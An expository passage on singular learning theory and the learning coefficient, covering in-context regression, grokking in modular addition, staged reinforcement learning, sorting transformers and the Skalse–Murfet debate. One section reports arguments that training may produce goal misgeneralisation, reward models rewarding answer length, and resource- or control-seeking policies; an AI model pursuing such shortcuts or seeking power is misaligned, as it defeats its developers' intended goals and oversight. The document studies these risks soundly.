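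A Bayesian learner that had seen these sequences would therefore have moved away from ridge regression much earlier, provided the transformer can represent the memorising solution. Even at M = 64 the delay is too long, because the network starts to move away from ridge regression only after 9.4 million sequences, when the accuracy term is already about 360 million. One can keep the account by letting n stand for some unknown quantity that grows with training, but then it predicts only the order of events, not their timing.

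Carroll and colleagues leave the boundary as an open question and consider four explanations:

- The network may lack the capacity to memorise so many rules. Smaller networks did have a slightly lower boundary. On the other hand, 362 rules amount to only 2,896 numbers, so storage alone cannot be the obstacle.
- Training may have been too short. But near the boundary the turning points come at about 30,000 steps, and the runs were five times as long.
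- The network may become less able to change later in training.
- SGD may simply follow different principles from a Bayesian learner.

During training, the estimated LLC jumped for some values of M at about the time the network moved away from ridge regression, as the account implies. At larger M within the middle range, the jump was weak or absent. A general fall in the LLC across all the networks at about the same time may have hidden it.

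### Other explanations of the same detour

A trade-off between loss and complexity can explain the detour without geometry. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) treat the network's predictions as an average of the two estimators' predictions, weighted by each estimator's posterior probability. Training updates these probabilities. The model has three free parameters and assumes that the loss falls as a power law in the amount of data and that simpler estimators start with an advantage.

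They applied the model to linear regression, a task about drawing balls from urns, and a classification task. It closely matched the networks' predictions throughout training, including under conditions not used to fit its parameters. It also predicted that the time until a network switches to memorising grows faster than in proportion to the number of training tasks, and they report confirming this new prediction.

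This is a better test of timing than any that Carroll and colleagues offer, because it fits the free constants on some runs and then predicts others. It supports the idea of a trade-off, but not the claim that the LLC is the right measure of complexity, since the model never uses the networks' weights. In Carroll and colleagues' runs, the turning point moved later by a factor of 5.7 while M grew by a factor of 8, which is slightly less than proportional. The two results needn't conflict, because Carroll and colleagues recorded when the loss on new rules was lowest, not when memorising took over, and they were still raising the learning rate during this period.

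Other explanations do not rely on complexity. In a model by Nguyen and Reddy, which Carroll and colleagues summarise, the network acquires in-context learning faster than it memorises, and a penalty on the weights later suppresses in-context learning. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that, in a task both strategies can solve, the general strategy shares some of the network's components with the one that finally replaces it. Learning the final strategy can therefore help the general one appear, before competition between them drives it out.

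These results come from classification tasks, so they don't refute the account for regression. But they show that a strategy can appear and fade because of how fast it forms and which parts it shares with other strategies. The LLC measurements can't rule out this explanation, because gradient descent may also find the simpler solution faster. Separating the effects of complexity and learning speed would require changing a solution's complexity without changing how quickly the network learns it.

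### Stages in which the network gets simpler

If every sequence has a new rule, there is nothing to memorise, but training still has stages. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, trained a transformer with about 50,000 weights on this version of the task for 500,000 steps. They estimated the LLC at regular intervals and placed a boundary between stages wherever the smoothed LLC curve levelled off.

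| Steps | Change in loss | Change in estimated LLC | What changes in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | It learns to predict about zero for every input |
| 1,000 to 40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | It learns to use the earlier examples |
| 40,000 to 126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | It gets worse on unusually large inputs, and many weights go to zero |
| 126,000 to 320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | The same changes continue and spread to earlier layers |
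| 320,000 to 500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | No significant change found |

Zero is the best prediction for a network that ignores the examples, because the rules average to zero. In the first two stages, the loss falls and the LLC rises, as usual. The end of each stage is also clearly visible in the loss curve.

Over the next two stages, the LLC falls by 56 in total while the loss hardly changes. Many weights in the final normalisation layer, which rescales the network's internal signals, shrink to zero. The output then depends on only a few internal dimensions, and many other weights no longer affect it. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this explains part of the fall in the LLC. Five runs from different starting points went through the same five stages. Measures based on the curvature of the loss (the trace and largest eigenvalue of the Hessian) revealed only one of the four boundaries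 between stages.

So the LLC can detect a change that barely shows in the loss, but it does not explain the change. Although the free energy formula favours a lower LLC at equal loss, it does not explain why the simplification should begin at step 40,000, and Hoogland and colleagues say that no current theory accounts for these stages.

The general fall in the LLC in Carroll and colleagues' experiment may be the same kind of collapse. It happens at roughly the time when the networks near the upper boundary would have to start memorising, and this timing is the main evidence that they had become less able to change.

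### Staged learning from rewards

In reinforcement learning, a network acts in an environment and learns from rewards rather than correct answers. It adjusts its policy, which is its probability of choosing each action in each situation. The regret of a policy is the best achievable expected reward minus the policy's expected reward. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* extends the free energy formula to reinforcement learning, with regret in place of the loss.

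The extension defines a posterior proportional to exp(−n Gₙ(w)) φ(w), where Gₙ is the average regret estimated from n recorded episodes. Because older versions of the policy may have produced these episodes, the estimate multiplies each episode's regret by the probability of its actions under the policy w, divided by their probability under the policy that produced them. The result has the same form as Watanabe's, n Gₙ + λ log n plus smaller terms.

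The proof requires that no possible episode earns more than the best expected reward from its starting position. This holds, for example, if actions have predictable effects and the network can represent an optimal policy. For a policy that is only locally optimal, the proof needs a further condition on the variance, as in Watanabe's theorem, which has to be checked case by case. This applies to the intermediate policies in the experiment.

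In that experiment, a mouse moves on an 11 × 11 grid to find a piece of cheese. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese at the first step and 2 per cent less for each further step. In 40 per cent of the episodes, the cheese is in the top-left corner, and in the others it is equally likely to be in any square. There are only 14,520 ways to place the mouse and the cheese, so the researchers could calculate the regret exactly. They trained a convolutional network with a standard policy-gradient method and repeated the run 25 times.

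The typical run passed through three policies:

- The mouse moves up or left at random, wherever the cheese is. The average estimated LLC was 28.
- It heads straight for the corner, passing through the cheese if that is on the way. The average was 126.
- It takes a shortest path to the cheese. The average was 329.

Each change of policy brought a sharp drop in regret and a sharp rise in the LLC. The researchers call this pattern "opposing staircases" and had predicted both changes from the theory. The rise in the LLC is the more specific prediction, since others had already observed staged learning in reinforcement learning.

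The researchers chose these settings because they gave the highest proportion of runs with all three policies. When the reward fell by 1 per cent per step instead of 2, the networks skipped the middle policy. The theory allows such skips but did not predict where they would occur. The researchers fitted the time of the first change with a linear formula in the training settings, and did not calculate the timing of the changes from the LLC. Absolute timing is also harder to predict here than in supervised learning, because counting the cheese as 10 points instead of 1 makes the regret ten times as large and moves the crossover to a smaller n, although the task is the same.

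### Simple but unintended solutions

The second policy in the grid experiment would look successful in many episodes, but it goes to the corner rather than to the cheese. Earlier work had shown that a network trained only with cheese in the corner keeps going there when the cheese is elsewhere. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. In the mixed environment, the training data penalise the corner policy, but the network keeps it for a long time, and stopping training during that period would leave an agent with the wrong goal.

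Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that alignment training could have the same problem. They imagine a developer who writes a constitution and thousands of pages of specifications, which together single out one intended behaviour. To follow these documents exactly, the network must represent many rules, exceptions and moral distinctions. A heuristic that complies in most training cases might need far fewer effective parameters, in which case the trade-off would favour the heuristic at first.

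Suppose the heuristic fails on one training example in 10,000 and each failure lowers the log-likelihood by 5. Its average loss is then 0.0005 higher than that of the intended behaviour. If the LLC of the intended behaviour is higher by 100, a Bayesian learner would begin to favour that behaviour at about 3 million examples. With one million, it would still strongly favour the heuristic. Rare failures are therefore the hardest to remove by training, although they may matter most.

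*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* extends the argument to reward models, which are networks trained on human preferences to score a language model's answers. A reward model may learn that people prefer longer answers, because that is simpler than judging quality. The paper also suggests that gaining resources or control could be a simple policy that works fairly well in many environments, and that training might produce it instead of a separate good policy for each.

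All of this is inference, and nobody has observed this trade-off deciding the outcome of alignment training. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues call the theory a "proof-of-concept", and they assume that SGD favours the same solutions as the posterior for some sample size n that increases during training. They also acknowledge that current methods are surprisingly effective at turning text predictors into assistants. Their main experimental support is the regression result, in which the simpler solution generalises to new rules and more training leads to memorising. A preference for simplicity can therefore help or harm, depending on which solution is simpler.

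However, the regression result makes one part of the worry more serious, because with 362 or more rules the networks kept the simpler, less accurate solution far longer than the Bayesian formula predicts. If the same happened in alignment training, collecting enough data to pass the calculated crossover would not guarantee the intended behaviour. We don't know whether it would happen, because no one has compared the LLC of an intended behaviour with that of a shortcut in a network under alignment training.

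## Modular addition and sorting: sudden generalisation

Some of the regression networks generalised first and memorised later, but networks trained on small arithmetic tasks often do the reverse. They fit all their training examples early, keep getting unseen ones wrong for a long time, and then improve on them quite suddenly. Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI reported this in 2022 and named it grokking. If the memorising and generalising solutions fit the training data almost equally well, the free energy formula implies that the learning coefficient determines which is preferred.

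### A lookup table or a clock

The usual example is modular addition. The network receives two whole numbers, a and b, from 0 to p − 1, and must output the remainder when their sum is divided by p. If p = 53, there are 2,809 possible pairs. Researchers train the network on some of them and test it on the rest. The network can be tiny. Google's PAIR research group demonstrates grokking with 24 neurons and addition modulo 67.

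The memorising solution works like a lookup table, with a stored answer for each training pair, and is useless for any other pair.

Neel Nanda and colleagues found the general solution by reverse-engineering a trained network. It works like a clock face. The network turns a into the angle 360° · k · a/p, where the whole number k is the frequency, does the same with b, and adds the two angles. Each candidate answer c also has an angle, and its score is the cosine of the difference between that angle and the sum. The right answer scores highest, and because full turns make no difference, the remainder comes out automatically. With p = 53 and k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours 0.993, which is too close to be reliable. With k = 20 the same neighbours score −0.72, so combining several frequencies separates the right answer more clearly from the others.

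A neuron that squares its input can do the addition. If it receives cos α + cos β, the square contains 2 cos α cos β, which equals cos(α + β) + cos(α − β). The cos(α + β) term is useful, and the rest of the square is noise. The noise differs between neurons whose waves start at different points, and *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* proves that many such neurons together cancel it, much as in a majority vote.

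The training loss can stay almost flat while a network begins to generalise. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, trained 20 networks on addition modulo 31. Between updates 4,500 and 12,000, a window they had fixed in advance, every network got all its training pairs right and its training loss varied by less than 8 per cent, while accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to above 90 per cent. Their update rule takes steps of fixed length however small the gradient is, so the weights kept moving where ordinary training might have slowed down.

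Many explanations of grokking do not use the learning coefficient. Some researchers point to the slow shrinking of the weights under weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights towards zero. Others describe a competition between a memorising mechanism that forms quickly and a more efficient one that forms slowly. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, found that plain gradient descent on the whole training set can produce grokking without an explicit penalty. This training also has no batch noise, so it is hard to describe as sampling from a posterior.

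### Measured coefficients for adding and memorising

In a hackathon project, *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023) made the first LLC measurements on this task. They compared networks that had learned to add with networks of the same architecture that had to memorise a table of random answers, where the only regularity was that the order of the two inputs didn't matter.

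The estimate was close to 8p for the networks that add and about 0.8p² plus a constant for those that memorise, where 0.8p² is the number of training examples. At p = 25, this gives 200 for adding and 500 plus the constant for memorising. The quadratic fit became worse for larger p, where the networks no longer memorised the table well.

The growth rates are more convincing than the values. Panickssery and Vaintrob calculated that the simplest general solution should have a coefficient of 4p, half the 8p they measured. They define this coefficient as twice the exponent λ in the volume law, so their 8p corresponds to λ ≈ 4p if the estimates follow that definition. If their code returned Watanabe's estimate without doubling it, the measurement is four times too high.

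At p = 53, the trained networks contained between four and seven separate clock circuits, but the networks' learning coefficients agreed to within about 10 per cent. A count of curved directions would instead grow with the number of circuits. Panickssery and Vaintrob explain the result by comparing the loss to u²v², whose zeros form a cross with the same λ as either arm alone. Each circuit would correspond to an arm if it were enough on its own to solve the task. They concede that this comparison is too simple, because several circuits together reach a much lower loss than it implies.

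These numbers may explain why a network needs enough data to grok. A memorised table becomes more complex with every example, while the complexity of the general solution is fixed. If we ignore the constant, the table is simpler below 8p examples, which for p = 53 is 424, or 15 per cent of all pairs. But this calculation combines measurements from two tasks. The figure for memorising comes from tables of random answers, whereas the alternative to the clock during grokking is a memorised table of sums.

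Panickssery and Vaintrob also estimated the LLC during training. They let the sampler move only at right angles to the gradient, to keep it from moving to a lower loss. They report that the estimate, calculated from training data alone, tracks the loss on unseen pairs and shows the transition. A reader of the post could not find the transition in the published curve. The estimate began to rise faster at about that point, but the reader suggested that the falling training loss could explain this.

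### Formulas for quadratic networks

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* argues that grokking is a move from a memorising region with a high LLC to a generalising one with a low LLC. It derives formulas for both kinds of solution in a network with one hidden layer of H units that square their inputs. The paper treats the training set as fixed, so both regions have a loss near zero. It does not claim that the formulas predict when the move happens.

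Each hidden unit has 2p input weights and p output weights. Multiplying the input weights by some number and dividing the output weights by its square changes nothing, so each unit has 3p − 1 directions that matter. If the units have no other redundancy, the general solution has

λ = ½H(3p − 1).

This is just half the number of weights, after removing the boring symmetry. For the memorising solution, the paper assumes that the hidden layer stays frozen at its random starting values and only the output weights learn. It then obtains a range,

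½p(2p − 1) ≤ λ ≤ ½pH,

for widths above 2p − 1 and well below p².

The formulas rank the two solutions in the wrong order. In the paper's main experiment, p = 53 and H = 1,024, so λ is between about 2,800 and 27,100 for the memorising solution and 80,896 for the general one. The comparison is unfair, because the memorising figure leaves out the hidden weights and the general figure includes them. The paper allows for a general solution with fewer than H distinct units. Its λ would fall below the top of the memorising range with fewer than about a third of the 1,024 units, and below the whole range with 35 or fewer. But the paper does not show that the trained networks use so few.

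The figure of 80,896 is also impossible on the formula's own terms, because it requires 161,792 independent directions and the weights can influence only 148,877 numbers (53 outputs for each of 2,809 pairs). The derivation requires inputs varied enough to distinguish any two quadratic functions, but these pairs of whole numbers are not varied enough to do so.

The experiments support the thesis better than the formulas do. Across 100 runs, the estimated LLC rose to a peak and then fell, while training accuracy stayed the same and accuracy on unseen pairs climbed steeply. These changes were in the predicted direction. However, the LLC added little information beyond curvature during grokking itself, because the trace of the Hessian, an ordinary measure of curvature, rose and fell with it until the end of the transition. The two separated only afterwards, when the LLC fell to a plateau and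 the trace rose.

The final LLC also grew in proportion to p and to H, matching the formula. The growth with width conflicts with Panickssery and Vaintrob's result, in which larger networks had only slightly higher LLC estimates. The architectures and sampler settings differed, and nobody has worked out which difference is responsible. If the LLC grows with width, it can't measure the clock algorithm alone.

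### Free energy and the length of the delay

Chemists use Arrhenius's law for waiting times. The time a reaction takes grows exponentially with the energy barrier that the molecules have to cross. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, proposes a similar law for the number of steps r between memorising and generalising:

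r ∝ exp(β_eff ΔF).

Here ΔF is the difference in free energy between the two solutions, and β_eff depends on settings such as the learning rate and batch size. The formula leaves out the barrier between the solutions. How long training stays at the first solution depends on the height of that barrier, and ΔF is a poor guide to it. Lakkapragada lists a method for estimating the barrier as future work.

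The first test used 500 networks trained on 40 per cent of the pairs for p = 53, and 168 of the networks grokked. A straight line fitted to log r against ΔF had a negative slope and a low R², so ΔF explained little of the variation in log r. Lakkapragada counts the slope as consistent with the hypothesis, but the signs are inconsistent. Lakkapragada defines ΔF as the earlier free energy minus the later one and then calls it negative, which would mean that free energy rises during grokking. With a positive β_eff, the formula as written predicts a positive slope, so it is unclear whether larger drops in free energy went with longer or shorter waits. Leaving out the 332 networks that never grokked also removes the longest waits from the sample.

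A second test used 60 of the small autoencoders that learn polygons. The slope was positive, but it became negative with a cruder method of detecting transitions, and Lakkapragada calls the experiment inconclusive.

Results in the same paper give a reason to doubt the λ estimates used to calculate ΔF. Fitting a polynomial is a regular problem, so λ should be half the number of coefficients. The estimates were lower than that, and lowest when the inputs came from a narrow interval around zero. The sampler probably missed many directions, since high powers of numbers below 1 hardly affect the loss. Lakkapragada suggests instead that restricting the inputs makes the model singular, but that can't be right, because two different polynomials never agree on a whole interval.

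Lakkapragada also mentions an unpublished comparison on a sine-wave task, in which a wide ReLU network that memorised had a lower LLC than a linear model that generalised. A low LLC evidently does not identify the solution that generalises when the models being compared have different parameters.

### How two attention heads divide a list

In modular addition, there are two solutions to distinguish using the LLC. A transformer that sorts lists passes through several, which are visible directly in its weights. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer with two attention heads on lists of ten different numbers from 0 to 50. The network receives the unsorted list and then outputs the sorted one, one number at a time. The losses on training and unseen lists fall together, so the network doesn't grok.

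An attention head does two things: one set of weights determines which earlier numbers it attends to, and another determines how those numbers affect the output. To sort, a head attends most to the smallest number in the list that is larger than the current one, and copies it. The training went through these stages:

| Stage | What the heads do | Loss | Estimated LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial learning, about 100 steps | Begin to copy numbers | Falls steeply | Rises fast |
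| Overlap | Both copy, with overlapping ranges of numbers | Nearly flat | Nearly flat |
| Splitting | Each copies its own separate ranges | Falls | Falls moderately, then settles |

With ordinary random lists, where neighbouring numbers in the sorted list differ by 4.7 on average, the network stopped at the split. Urdshals and Urdshals also trained it on lists with an average gap of 2.2. On these lists, one head's ranges kept shrinking and the LLC kept falling. When the ranges could shrink no further, that head switched to lowering the score of every number it attended to, while the other head copied them all. Researchers had already found this arrangement, called copy suppression, in the language model GPT-2. Removing the suppressing head left the accuracy unchanged and raised the loss slightly.

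The final LLC was considerably lower with copy suppression than with the split. The network also did worse on lists with wider gaps, so in this case the simpler solution generalised less well to a different kind of input.

Weight decay cannot fully explain the simplification, because the heads still split without it, though less cleanly. In a variant without layer normalisation, weight decay first produced a useless simplification, sharply reducing the rank of the heads' matrices while the network still sorted with only 20 per cent accuracy. The LLC did not begin to fall until the useful simplification later, when the heads split.

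The split is a problem for the hypothesis that transitions in training have Bayesian antecedents. Ignoring constants, the hypothesis rules out a move to a solution with both a lower loss and a lower LLC, but going from overlap to splitting lowers both. One can keep the hypothesis by denying that the overlap stage is a proper critical point, but then the LLC of that stage has no exact meaning.

Urdshals and Urdshals found an asymmetry that looks more like a barrier. A network with split heads changed to copy suppression after further training on lists with small gaps, but one with copy suppression did not change back when trained further on ordinary lists. They suggest that a region with a lower LLC is broader and so harder to leave. They also offer a simpler explanation, that a head can shrink its ranges gradually until it switches to suppression, but no equally gradual path leads back.

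### Neurons as independent draws

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, explain the change from memorising to clock-like features without using a singular point. They study networks trained with noisy gradient steps until equilibrium, when the weights are a sample from a Bayesian posterior. For modular addition, they use the quadratic network described above.

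Their method, mean-field theory, comes from the physics of systems with many particles. One neuron among a thousand hardly affects the network's output, so one can treat each neuron as responding on its own to the error that the whole network still makes. That error depends on all the neurons, so their responses must together produce the same error they are responding to. This condition gives an equation whose solution is a probability distribution, and each neuron's weights are an independent sample from it.

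For modular addition, the distribution separates into frequencies. Let Φ be the strength of one frequency in a neuron's input weights. Minus the logarithm of its probability density is then proportional to p times

S(Φ) = Φ − u a² Φ² + (g/3) Φ³.

The first term is the prior's penalty on large weights. The second favours neurons that reduce the error. In this term, a is the share of the target that the network still gets wrong, and u increases as the training noise decreases. The third, with strength g, is an extra penalty that Rubin and colleagues chose because it keeps the frequencies separate in the calculation.

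When u is small, S is lowest at Φ = 0, and neurons have no preferred frequency. As u grows, a second minimum forms at a positive Φ. Once this minimum is as low as the first, some neurons move there and begin to compute cosines. This reduces a, which raises the second minimum again and keeps the other neurons at Φ = 0. The network is then a mixture of the two kinds of neuron, like vapour in which droplets have begun to form, and eventually all the neurons specialise. In a numerical solution with p = 401 and 1,000 neurons, the mixture appears when the noise variance falls to 0.227 and lasts until it reaches 0.175. Between these values the error falls by about 30 per cent.

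Rubin and colleagues' theory explains how clock-like neurons appear as the noise falls, but not why a network under ordinary training takes so long to develop them. *Mean field sequence* (Vaintrob and Greenspan, 2026) overstates the result by calling it a complete explanation of the modular addition network, verified "to extremely high precision". The close match that Rubin and colleagues show with 200 trained networks is for a different task, learning a cubic polynomial. For modular addition, they solve their equations numerically and note that the result agrees with the cosine weights in Gromov's networks. Their calculation also uses all the pairs as data, leaving none unseen, and they say this approximation removes the generalisation side of grokking.

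In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Vaintrob objects that real networks are not in the singular limit, with this case as the first example. In the mean-field account, every neuron contributes equally to the leading term of the free energy, and each contribution is an integral over the whole distribution of neurons. No single solution and its surroundings dominate. Vaintrob expects this to hold until the number of examples is exponential in the number of neurons.

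### Observations that would decide between the accounts

Watanabe's λ is always rational and the mean-field coefficient generally isn't, but no measurement could show this difference. Growth with width doesn't distinguish the accounts either, because a fixed contribution per neuron and the formula ½H(3p − 1) both imply it.

In *Generalization and infinite width* (2026), Vaintrob describes a result, obtained with Kaarel Hänni, on how the prior affects Bayesian learning in very wide networks. These networks generalise poorly if the prior's pull towards zero is weak relative to their width. If the pull is strong, they can learn anything that narrower networks can, and from a reasonable number of examples. The prior affects only the lower-order terms in Watanabe's formula, but these can matter, as they did in the autoencoder.

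A better test is to vary the temperature. If a singular point governs the posterior, the average excess loss is λ/(nβ), so the estimate of λ should stay the same over a wide range of nβ. If the mean-field account is right, the estimate should change along a curve calculated beforehand from the distribution of neurons. Vaintrob says that in practice the estimate doesn't level off as singular learning theory predicts, but gives no measurements. A wide spread of curvatures also makes the estimate drift, so to support the mean-field account, the drift would have to follow the calculated curve.

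One could also exchange neurons between networks. If neurons are independent draws from one distribution, a new network built from the hidden units of many separately sampled networks, with each unit keeping its own output weights, should still perform modular addition. If the networks are instead near a singular solution whose units have to compensate for one another exactly, a random mixture should fail. Vaintrob and Greenspan tried something similar on a toy task with two input numbers. They trained 2,048 neurons separately, each in response to the fixed output of a finished network, and together the neurons reached nearly the same loss as that network. Repeating this experiment on modular addition, with networks sampled at equilibrium and at several temperatures, would test both accounts on the task they disagree about.

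## Polynomials and Turing machines: what counts as simple

Researchers who use singular learning theory usually call a solution with a low learning coefficient "simple". In everyday use, a simple rule is one with a short description, and people expect such rules to hold for new cases. The theorems don't involve description length, and whether a low coefficient corresponds to a short description depends on how the model maps parameters to functions.

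### A polynomial model that favours high powers

Joar Skalse, a co-author of Mingard and colleagues' study of SGD, tried to separate the two meanings with a counterexample. Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, uses the model

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅.

The model has 15 parameters but can express only polynomials of degree four or less. Suppose the training data consist of one example, x = 1 and y = 1. The functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit. Skalse regards the constant 1 as the simplest and claims that x⁴ has the lowest learning coefficient, because its parameters can be changed in more directions without changing the function.

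The claim about the coefficient is wrong, although the model does favour x⁴. If x = 1 is the only input, the loss depends only on the sum of the polynomial's five coefficients. Changing θ₁ always changes that sum at the same rate, so the solutions form a smooth surface and λ is 1/2 everywhere on it.

To rank the five functions, we need data that distinguish them. Let the inputs take at least five different values, and let one of the functions generate the answers. The excess loss then behaves like the sum of five squared errors, one for each coefficient of the polynomial. Since no two coefficients share a parameter, the posterior integral splits into five factors, and their exponents add. Each coefficient contributes 1/2 to λ, whether it should be 0 or 1 and however many parameters it multiplies together, so the total is 5/2 for all five functions.

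The multiplicity m does differ. When a product of k parameters should be zero, k surfaces of solutions cross at the origin and that factor has m = k. When the product should be 1, the solutions form a smooth surface and m = 1.

| True function | λ | m | Volume of nearby settings, relative to the constant 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x⁴ | 5/2 | 11 | 31 |
| x³ | 5/2 | 10 | 7.3 |
| x² | 5/2 | 9 | 3.0 |
| x | 5/2 | 8 | 1.6 |
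| 1 | 5/2 | 7 | 1 |

The last column counts the parameter settings, drawn uniformly between −2 and 2, for which all five coefficients are within 0.03 of their targets. The model favours x⁴ because a product of five random numbers is often close to zero and seldom close to 1. This effect appears only in the log log n term of the free energy formula.

In the discussion below the post, Murfet also wrote that he wasn't sure which of two functions had the lower coefficient. He was looking at an earlier version with the parameters in the opposite order, which Skalse corrected after another reader noticed the mistake. Murfet still agreed that one can build a model in which the intuitively simpler function has the higher λ. The two-parameter model f(x) = a³ + bx is an example. If the true function is x, the excess loss near a = 0 grows like a⁶, and λ is 1/6 + 1/2 = 2/3. If the true function is the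 constant 1, λ is 1.

### What the theory leaves out

The polynomial is part of an argument about generalisation from little data. Skalse points out that a network with 500,000 weights can learn from 50,000 images of digits and do well on new ones, even though it could have fitted the training images and got the new ones wrong. We can check this by training it on deliberately wrong labels. Something must therefore make the network favour some of the functions that fit the training data over others. Researchers call this preference its inductive bias.

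A Bayesian learner's inductive bias comes from its prior over parameters and the map from parameters to functions. Skalse objects that singular learning theory abstracts away from both. Its theorems hold for almost any prior and any analytic map, including the polynomial model's, so they can't explain why neural networks in particular do well. Skalse calls the theory's result on generalisation "a kind of Bayesian sleight of hand", because it guarantees good predictions only relative to the learner's prior.

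Skalse also doesn't think that the limit of infinite data needs a new explanation. Classical learning theory already shows that a model of limited capacity will predict nearly as well as it can once it has enough examples, and the number it needs is roughly its capacity divided by the square of the permitted error. The puzzle is why neural networks need far fewer examples than that.

Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, objected to the premise in a comment on the post. Forré pointed out that the learning coefficient depends on the true distribution, the prior and the map from parameters to distributions. Skalse's own example relies on this dependence, because the arrangement of the products creates the bias. Forré also cited the λ/n formula as a satisfying result about generalisation, though it applies to Bayesian learners rather than networks trained in the usual way.

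Forré is right that the coefficient λ depends on the map, and anyone who knows the map can in principle calculate λ. But this doesn't answer Skalse's question about which functions a neural network's map favours, and none of Watanabe's theorems address it.

Murfet's reply distinguishes two kinds of complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes it. The LLC measures how much more information it takes, within a given model, to make an almost correct parameter setting slightly more accurate. Murfet says the two are related, but depending on the model, this refinement can take less information near a complicated function than near a simple one.

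Murfet also divides the puzzle of generalisation into two questions. The first is how a model with far more parameters than it seems to need can generalise at all. He thinks the theory nearly settles this, if its assumptions about large data sets, the variance condition and the link between SGD and the posterior hold. The second is why neural networks, among all such models, generalise well on the problems people care about. He considers the known results "far from resolving" this question, which the theory reduces to why networks have low learning coefficients on natural data.

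The polynomial model has 15 parameters, but its λ is 5/2, the same as for an ordinary polynomial with five free coefficients. Both have an expected error of about 2.5/n, so the ten extra parameters don't increase the error to leading order. But they still bias the model towards x⁴ when data are scarce, and there is no good reason to prefer x⁴.

### Where the exchange ended

Skalse accepted Murfet's division into two questions and said that his criticism was exactly the second. The two also agreed on the mathematics. Murfet said he had met people who believed the theory had already explained why networks generalise, and he agreed that it was fair to criticise how its proponents had presented it. He thought the theory's value lay in explaining phase transitions and the emergence of structure, and Skalse thought it might well help there, for instance with grokking.

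Skalse also expects that in actual neural networks a low λ "almost certainly is correlated with simplicity". One participant's reason was that if a narrow network generates the data, a wider network can fit them with neurons to spare, which leaves more parameters free and lowers λ. In deep linear networks, a target of lower rank provably has a lower λ. However, the architecture defines what counts as simple here, and Skalse replied that the participant's argument assumes the world resembles small networks.

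Skalse's own explanation has a similar gap. Skalse argues that a neural network's map from parameters to functions gives exponentially more volume to functions of low Kolmogorov complexity, and that SGD picks roughly at random among the parameter settings that fit the data. If so, the geometry is unnecessary. But another participant pointed out that half of the first claim holds for every map that is easy to describe. A function that takes K bits to describe can't fill much more than a share 2^(−K) of the parameter space, because otherwise pointing to its region would be a shorter description. This limit also applies to polynomial models. It prevents complicated functions from having large regions, but it doesn't guarantee that useful simple functions have large ones. Why they so often do in neural networks remains unexplained.

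### Whether the crossing points matter

Skalse also objects to the assumption that the loss is analytic. According to singular learning theory, if this assumption holds and there is enough data, the posterior concentrates near the most singular solutions, such as the point where two valleys cross. Skalse's example is the loss min(|x|, |y|), which is zero on both axes, like x²y², but has sharp creases. A random walker in this landscape would spend most of its time away from the point where the axes cross.

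When x and y range from −1 to 1, the central square where both are between −0.1 and 0.1 covers 1 per cent of the total area. For min(|x|, |y|), this square contains about 10 per cent of the near-optimal area at every small tolerance. For x²y², it contains 18 per cent at a tolerance of 0.0001 and 55 per cent at 10⁻⁸, and its share approaches 100 per cent as the tolerance goes to zero. So even in the analytic case, the posterior would need something like 100 million samples to put half its mass near the crossing.

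Skalse notes that networks with ReLU units have non-analytic losses, so the concentration might fail for them. The example doesn't show that it does. If a single ReLU neuron has input weight b, output weight a, a target of zero, and inputs equally likely to be positive or negative, its excess loss is proportional to a²b², so it has the analytic kind of crossing. Skalse also concedes that analytic functions can approximate the ReLU, and worries about the corners only in combination with the infinite-data limit.

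Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, doubted that the crossing points matter. A computer stores each weight with finite precision, so a network has finitely many possible settings, and one can count how many compute each function. The posterior weight of a function is that count multiplied by the Boltzmann factor, exp(−nL), where L is the function's loss. Erdil argued that this product captures the trade-off between fit and simplicity without any algebraic geometry.

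Readers objected that the sum can't distinguish between two settings that compute the same function. In the model f(x) = abx with a target of zero, the settings (0, 0) and (1, 0) compute the same function and so have the same loss, but singular learning theory favours the neighbourhood of (0, 0). Erdil replied that rounding the functions as well as the weights recovers this preference, since many settings near (0, 0) then count as computing zero. But it is unclear why anyone would need to know which setting the learner is near if they all make the same predictions. Networks also keep working when engineers store their weights less precisely, which suggests to Erdil that the infinitely fine structure of the loss is not essential.

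Erdil's sum is enough in principle to predict what a Bayesian learner outputs. But nobody can do the counting for a real network, whereas researchers can at least estimate an LLC. The sum also ignores differences between mechanisms that give the same answers, and interpretability researchers want to find those differences.

### Programs as points in a loss landscape

Murfet and Troiani (2025), in *Programs as Singularities*, study this last problem for Turing machines, computer programs whose mechanism is known exactly. A Turing machine has a tape of symbols and an internal state. At each step it reads one symbol and uses a table to determine which symbol to write, which state to enter next, and whether to move left, move right or stay. A universal machine can run any such program by looking up the program's table on a separate tape.

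Murfet and Troiani make programs continuous by replacing every entry in the table with a probability distribution over its possible values. The universal machine draws a fresh value each time it reads an entry. An ordinary program is the special case in which every draw has a certain outcome, and the points near it are the same program with occasional read errors.

The data are input strings with the correct yes-or-no answers. The universal machine runs the noisy program for a fixed number of steps, and the state it ends in is the answer. The loss is the usual one, slightly smoothed so that it is never infinite. For calculations, Murfet and Troiani replace the excess loss with a polynomial,

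H(w) = the average over inputs of (probability of a wrong answer)²,

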